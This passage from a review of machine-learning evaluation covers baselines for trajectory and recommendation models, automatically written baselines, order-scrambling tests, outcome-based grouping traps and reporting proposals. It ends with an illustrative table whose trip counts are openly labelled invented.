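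The same recipe would work for trips. For example, c could count a person's past departures from the current place, and f could hold out the trips with the lowest counts.

Navarro and colleagues then compare each model with a reference:

ratio = (reference's error) / (model's error)

score = √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-out scenes)

Each score is an average over five error measures, which cover distance, misses and collisions. The quality score compares a model with a small network that takes only the car's own path as input. The stability score compares the model with the same model trained and tested on a random split. The table averages the scores over the three shifts.

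| Model | Parameters | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Small reference network | 0.6 million | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly reversed. The small network is the most stable because it performed poorly to begin with. On the dangerous scenes, its predicted final position was off by 11.3 metres, against 2.4 for Wayformer. A small drop in performance on new data therefore doesn't show that a model is good, and it is more useful to compare models on the same held-out scenes. Stability also depends on how hard those scenes are. On the unfamiliar road layouts, the small network's final error was 7.7 metres, compared with 10.7 on a random test set, probably because straight roads are easier.

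The small network did beat three of the four larger ones on collisions. In the dangerous scenes, 5.3% of its predictions collided with another road user, compared with 6.6% to 7.8% for Wayformer, MTR and SceneTransformer. Its 11-metre error makes it unusable in practice, but the result shows that lower distance errors don't always mean fewer collisions. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance. They considered using a constant-velocity rule as the reference but rejected it as too weak to make the gaps informative. Reporting a series of baselines of increasing strength avoids that choice, because the series can include both the constant-velocity rule and the small network.

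### The ladder of baselines

Each rung rules out a different explanation for a network's score.

| Baseline | Examples | What a tie with the network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | average response, most frequent place | the score rewards an average guess, or the inputs say little |
| One-step rule | first-order Markov chain, last value, seasonal naive | the network gains nothing from the longer history |
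| Linear or additive | linear regression, sum of single-gene effects | the network has found no useful interactions |
| Pooled pairwise | everyone's transitions, weighted sums over past items | the test doesn't reward combinations of items |
| Small network | a basic recurrent network | size and special design add little |

The baselines and the network need equal tuning. On Amazon data, SASRec's training recipe alone determined whether it beat the graph rule. Reporting the number of configurations tried for each model would let readers judge whether the comparison was fair.

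Good baselines take time to write, so Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, published between January 2024 and September 2026. For each task, Claude Opus 5 made five independent attempts. Each attempt produced one script, which could run for 30 minutes on four processors without pretrained weights. The researchers scored the results by simple baseline strength:

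strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (deep model's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a constant guess or a fixed rule. A baseline's strength is 0% if it only matches the trivial score and 100% if it matches the published network. Across the 36 studies, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. In 12 studies, the baseline matched or beat the network.

A baseline's strength depends heavily on the trivial predictor's score. In a task that involved predicting how chemicals change gene expression, the trivial predictor had a correlation of 0.862 with the truth and the published network had 0.973. A baseline with a correlation of 0.95 would have a strength of about 80%, or 98% if the trivial score were set at zero.

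Several features of the study make the headline figure less striking:

- Many of the baselines weren't simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees.
- The agent could often see the published score, because the task documentation stated it for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The agent never had the test answers, and each attempt ran only once, so knowing the target probably helped little.
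- Of the 180 attempts, 23 gave no scorable result. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.
- The researchers compared the baselines with published numbers and did not rerun the networks. All 36 studies had made their data public, so they may not be typical.

The method also uses each study's own test set. On one RNA folding task, the automatic baseline came close to the published network's F1 of 0.872, but an overall score doesn't measure how well either would do on a held-out family. Baselines of this kind would be more informative on a split by group. In all six tasks with a strength below 50%, the agent received raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates, similar to the inputs in this field, although baselines did well on several other tasks with such inputs.

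### Scrambling the history

A dataset can test sequence models only if the order of the sequence matters. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) checked this for 15 recommendation datasets, most of them common in the research literature. They trained SASRec and the recurrent network GRU4Rec on ordered histories, then tested each model on the real test histories and on the same histories in random order, keeping the item to be predicted in its place. If the score hardly changes, the model wasn't using the order.

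The study treats a fall in accuracy of less than 10% after scrambling the order of items as a sign of weak sequential structure. A second sign is that the model's ten recommendations barely change, meaning that the lists before and after scrambling have a Jaccard similarity above one-third, or more than five items in common. The third check needs no neural network. It counts the pairs of items that often occur in a row, before and after scrambling. In MovieLens (ML-20M), the count fell from 536 to zero, while in Gowalla it fell only from 26,181 to about 11,486.

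The 2026 journal version, *An Analysis of Sequential Patterns in Datasets for Evaluation of Sequential Recommendations*, extends the test to 19 datasets. *What Survives the Stress Test?* (2026), an overview of the journal issue, lists some of the paper's results. The table gives the change in SASRec's NDCG@10 after scrambling.

| Dataset | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp businesses | +5% | +4% |
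| RetailRocket shopping | −2% | −3% |
| Foursquare check-ins | −5% | −4% |
| Gowalla check-ins | −8% | −9% |
| MovieLens, ML-20M | −61% | −58% |
| Zvuk music | −70% | −61% |
| 30Music | −92% | −86% |

Klenitskiy and colleagues named five datasets as weakly sequential: Foursquare, Gowalla, RetailRocket, Steam and Yelp. How a dataset is filtered can change the verdict. On Amazon's Games data, the fall was 38% after the usual filter, which keeps only people and items with at least five reviews, but 6% when the researchers removed only people with fewer than two reviews.

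A large drop in performance after scrambling doesn't show that a dataset needs a deep model. SASRec lost 43% on Beauty, yet the pairwise probes beat it there. Scrambling also moves the most recent item, which is often the best predictor, so even a first-order Markov chain would do worse. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) reports that on sparse datasets SASRec's performance barely changes when only part of the history is out of order but drops sharply when all of it is. The journal version adds a method for separating patterns that depend on recency from those that depend on order.

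Another weakness of the test is that the model has never seen a scrambled history, so it may do badly because the input is unfamiliar, even if the order carries little information. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) avoids this by scrambling the training histories too and retraining, which takes more compute but gives a clearer result. The sequence models then lost their lead over other kinds of model, and SASRec fell behind Seq-KNN, a nearest-neighbour method.

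### Traps in grouping the test cases

The most serious mistake is to group test cases by something that includes the answer. Suppose ten test trips leave the station. Seven go to the office, and three go to the harbour, which no training trip ever reached. A Markov chain that always guesses the office is right 70% of the time. If a researcher puts trips with a new destination in a separate bin, the bin holds only the three harbour trips. The chain scores zero there, while a model that always guesses the harbour scores 100%. Nobody could use this result to choose a model, because the bin a trip belongs to is unknown until its destination is known. Grouping by history alone puts all ten trips in the same bin, where the chain scores 70% and the harbour model scores 30%.

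Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecast used the average of the distribution that produced each outcome, and the other was always 2.5 higher.

| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 0.64 | 1.35 |
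| Correct average plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The deliberately wrong forecast looks better on the extreme cases because it always guesses high and those cases have high outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating cases by their outcome biases the comparison, so reporting every group doesn't remove the problem. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by the forecast instead, since it exists before the outcome does. The warning sign that Zhang and colleagues proposed for cell responses, the distance from the predicted response to the nearest training response, can also be calculated before the outcome is known.

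Some results in the earlier sections may suffer from this. Luca and colleagues define overlap on the whole test trip and don't say whether they left out the destination. Including it would affect overlap from the end the most, because that measure starts its comparison at the last place. It would also exaggerate the drop on unfamiliar trips for both the chain and the networks, since both learn from past transitions, so it's unclear which it would favour. In Bontorin and colleagues' study, the same flaw would count against the individual chain, which can't predict a place that the person has never visited. Ding and colleagues' memorisable cases depend on the right answer by definition. Groups that depend on the answer can help explain why a model fails, but they are a poor guide to which model to use.

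The groups that matter most are often small, so their scores need uncertainty intervals. Reporting each group's size also lets readers check that the group scores, weighted by size, average to the full-test score. The Porto results that Luca and colleagues sorted by Jaccard overlap fail this check. STAN leads the chain by 0.144 on the full test set. For any mix of the five bins that gives this lead, the chain would score at least 0.380, but its published full-test score is 0.309. Either the bin scores or the full-test scores probably contain an error, or the researchers computed them on different trips. The 94% break-even share for Porto is unreliable because it combines the two sets of scores.

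A low score on unfamiliar cases may also mean that nobody could predict them. Luca and colleagues cite an analysis of phone records in which 93% of movements were potentially predictable. Other studies they cite found that this limit depends on the scale and processing of the data, and that people without a routine are harder to predict. Comparing two models within a bin is therefore more informative than measuring one model's drop between bins. Where researchers can repeat a measurement, they can estimate the best achievable score. Mejia and colleagues did this by using half the cells to predict the other half.

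Finally, a comparison must score the models on the same targets. *TraXion* (2026), which introduces a pretraining method for movement data, reports comparisons in which each model's code chose its own targets from the same test visits and ranked only the places in its own training data. A model that skips rare places gets an easier test. The paper therefore also compares TraXion with the strongest rival on the targets that both attempted. On the 127,107 shared targets in the Tokyo check-ins, TraXion had the right place in its top ten in 44.4% of cases and the rival in 38.3%.

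### Proposals for reporting

Luca and colleagues want every study of next-location prediction to include a Markov chain and to report scores on known and novel trips as well as the average. Han and colleagues ask designers of recommendation benchmarks to publish statistics that show which signals a dataset rewards, and ask model designers to choose datasets that test the ability they claim to improve. In forecasting, Saqur and colleagues propose compulsory baselines, and Moretti and colleagues propose a card of design choices. *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026), an overview of a recommender systems journal issue, lists an article by Dietmar Jannach and Li Chen on improving the standards of offline evaluation.

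Researchers recommend these practices, but they are not conditions of publication. Reviewers would struggle to enforce them by hand. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, and Ellington and colleagues note that reviewers rarely have the means to build their own baselines. Automatic baselines could make it practical to require these practices, as long as the benchmark's host also supplies a split by group.

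### A results table, filled in

The table below illustrates this kind of reporting for the New York trips in Bontorin and colleagues' preprint. The ACC@5 scores are real, but the trip counts are invented because the published tables don't give them. The counts are chosen so that the bins average to within 0.002 of every published full-test score. The last column gives the recurrent network's lead over the pooled Markov chain, with a 95% margin of error.

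| Overlap with the person's past trips | Trips | Pooled chain | Mixture of personal and pooled chains | Recurrent network | Network's lead over pooled chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 1,200 | 0.416 | 0.376 | 0.169 | −0.247 ± 0.035 |
| 20–40% | 1,300 | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.328 | −0.070 ± 0.037 |
| 40–60% | 3,600 | 0.453 | 0.637 | 0.599 | +0.146 ± 0.023 |
| 60–80% | 2,200 | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.925 | +0.379 ± 0.024 |
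| 80–100% | 1,700 | 0.698 | 0.948 | 0.979 | +0.281 ± 0.023 |
| All trips | 10,000 | 0.503 | 0.678 | 0.649 | +0.146 ± 0.014 |

A leaderboard would show only the last row, where the network comfortably beats the pooled chain. The first two rows show the network losing to the same chain on a quarter of the trips. Resampling people instead of trips would widen the margins of error. A stricter analysis would also recompute the overlap without the destination and add a row of scores for a constant guess.
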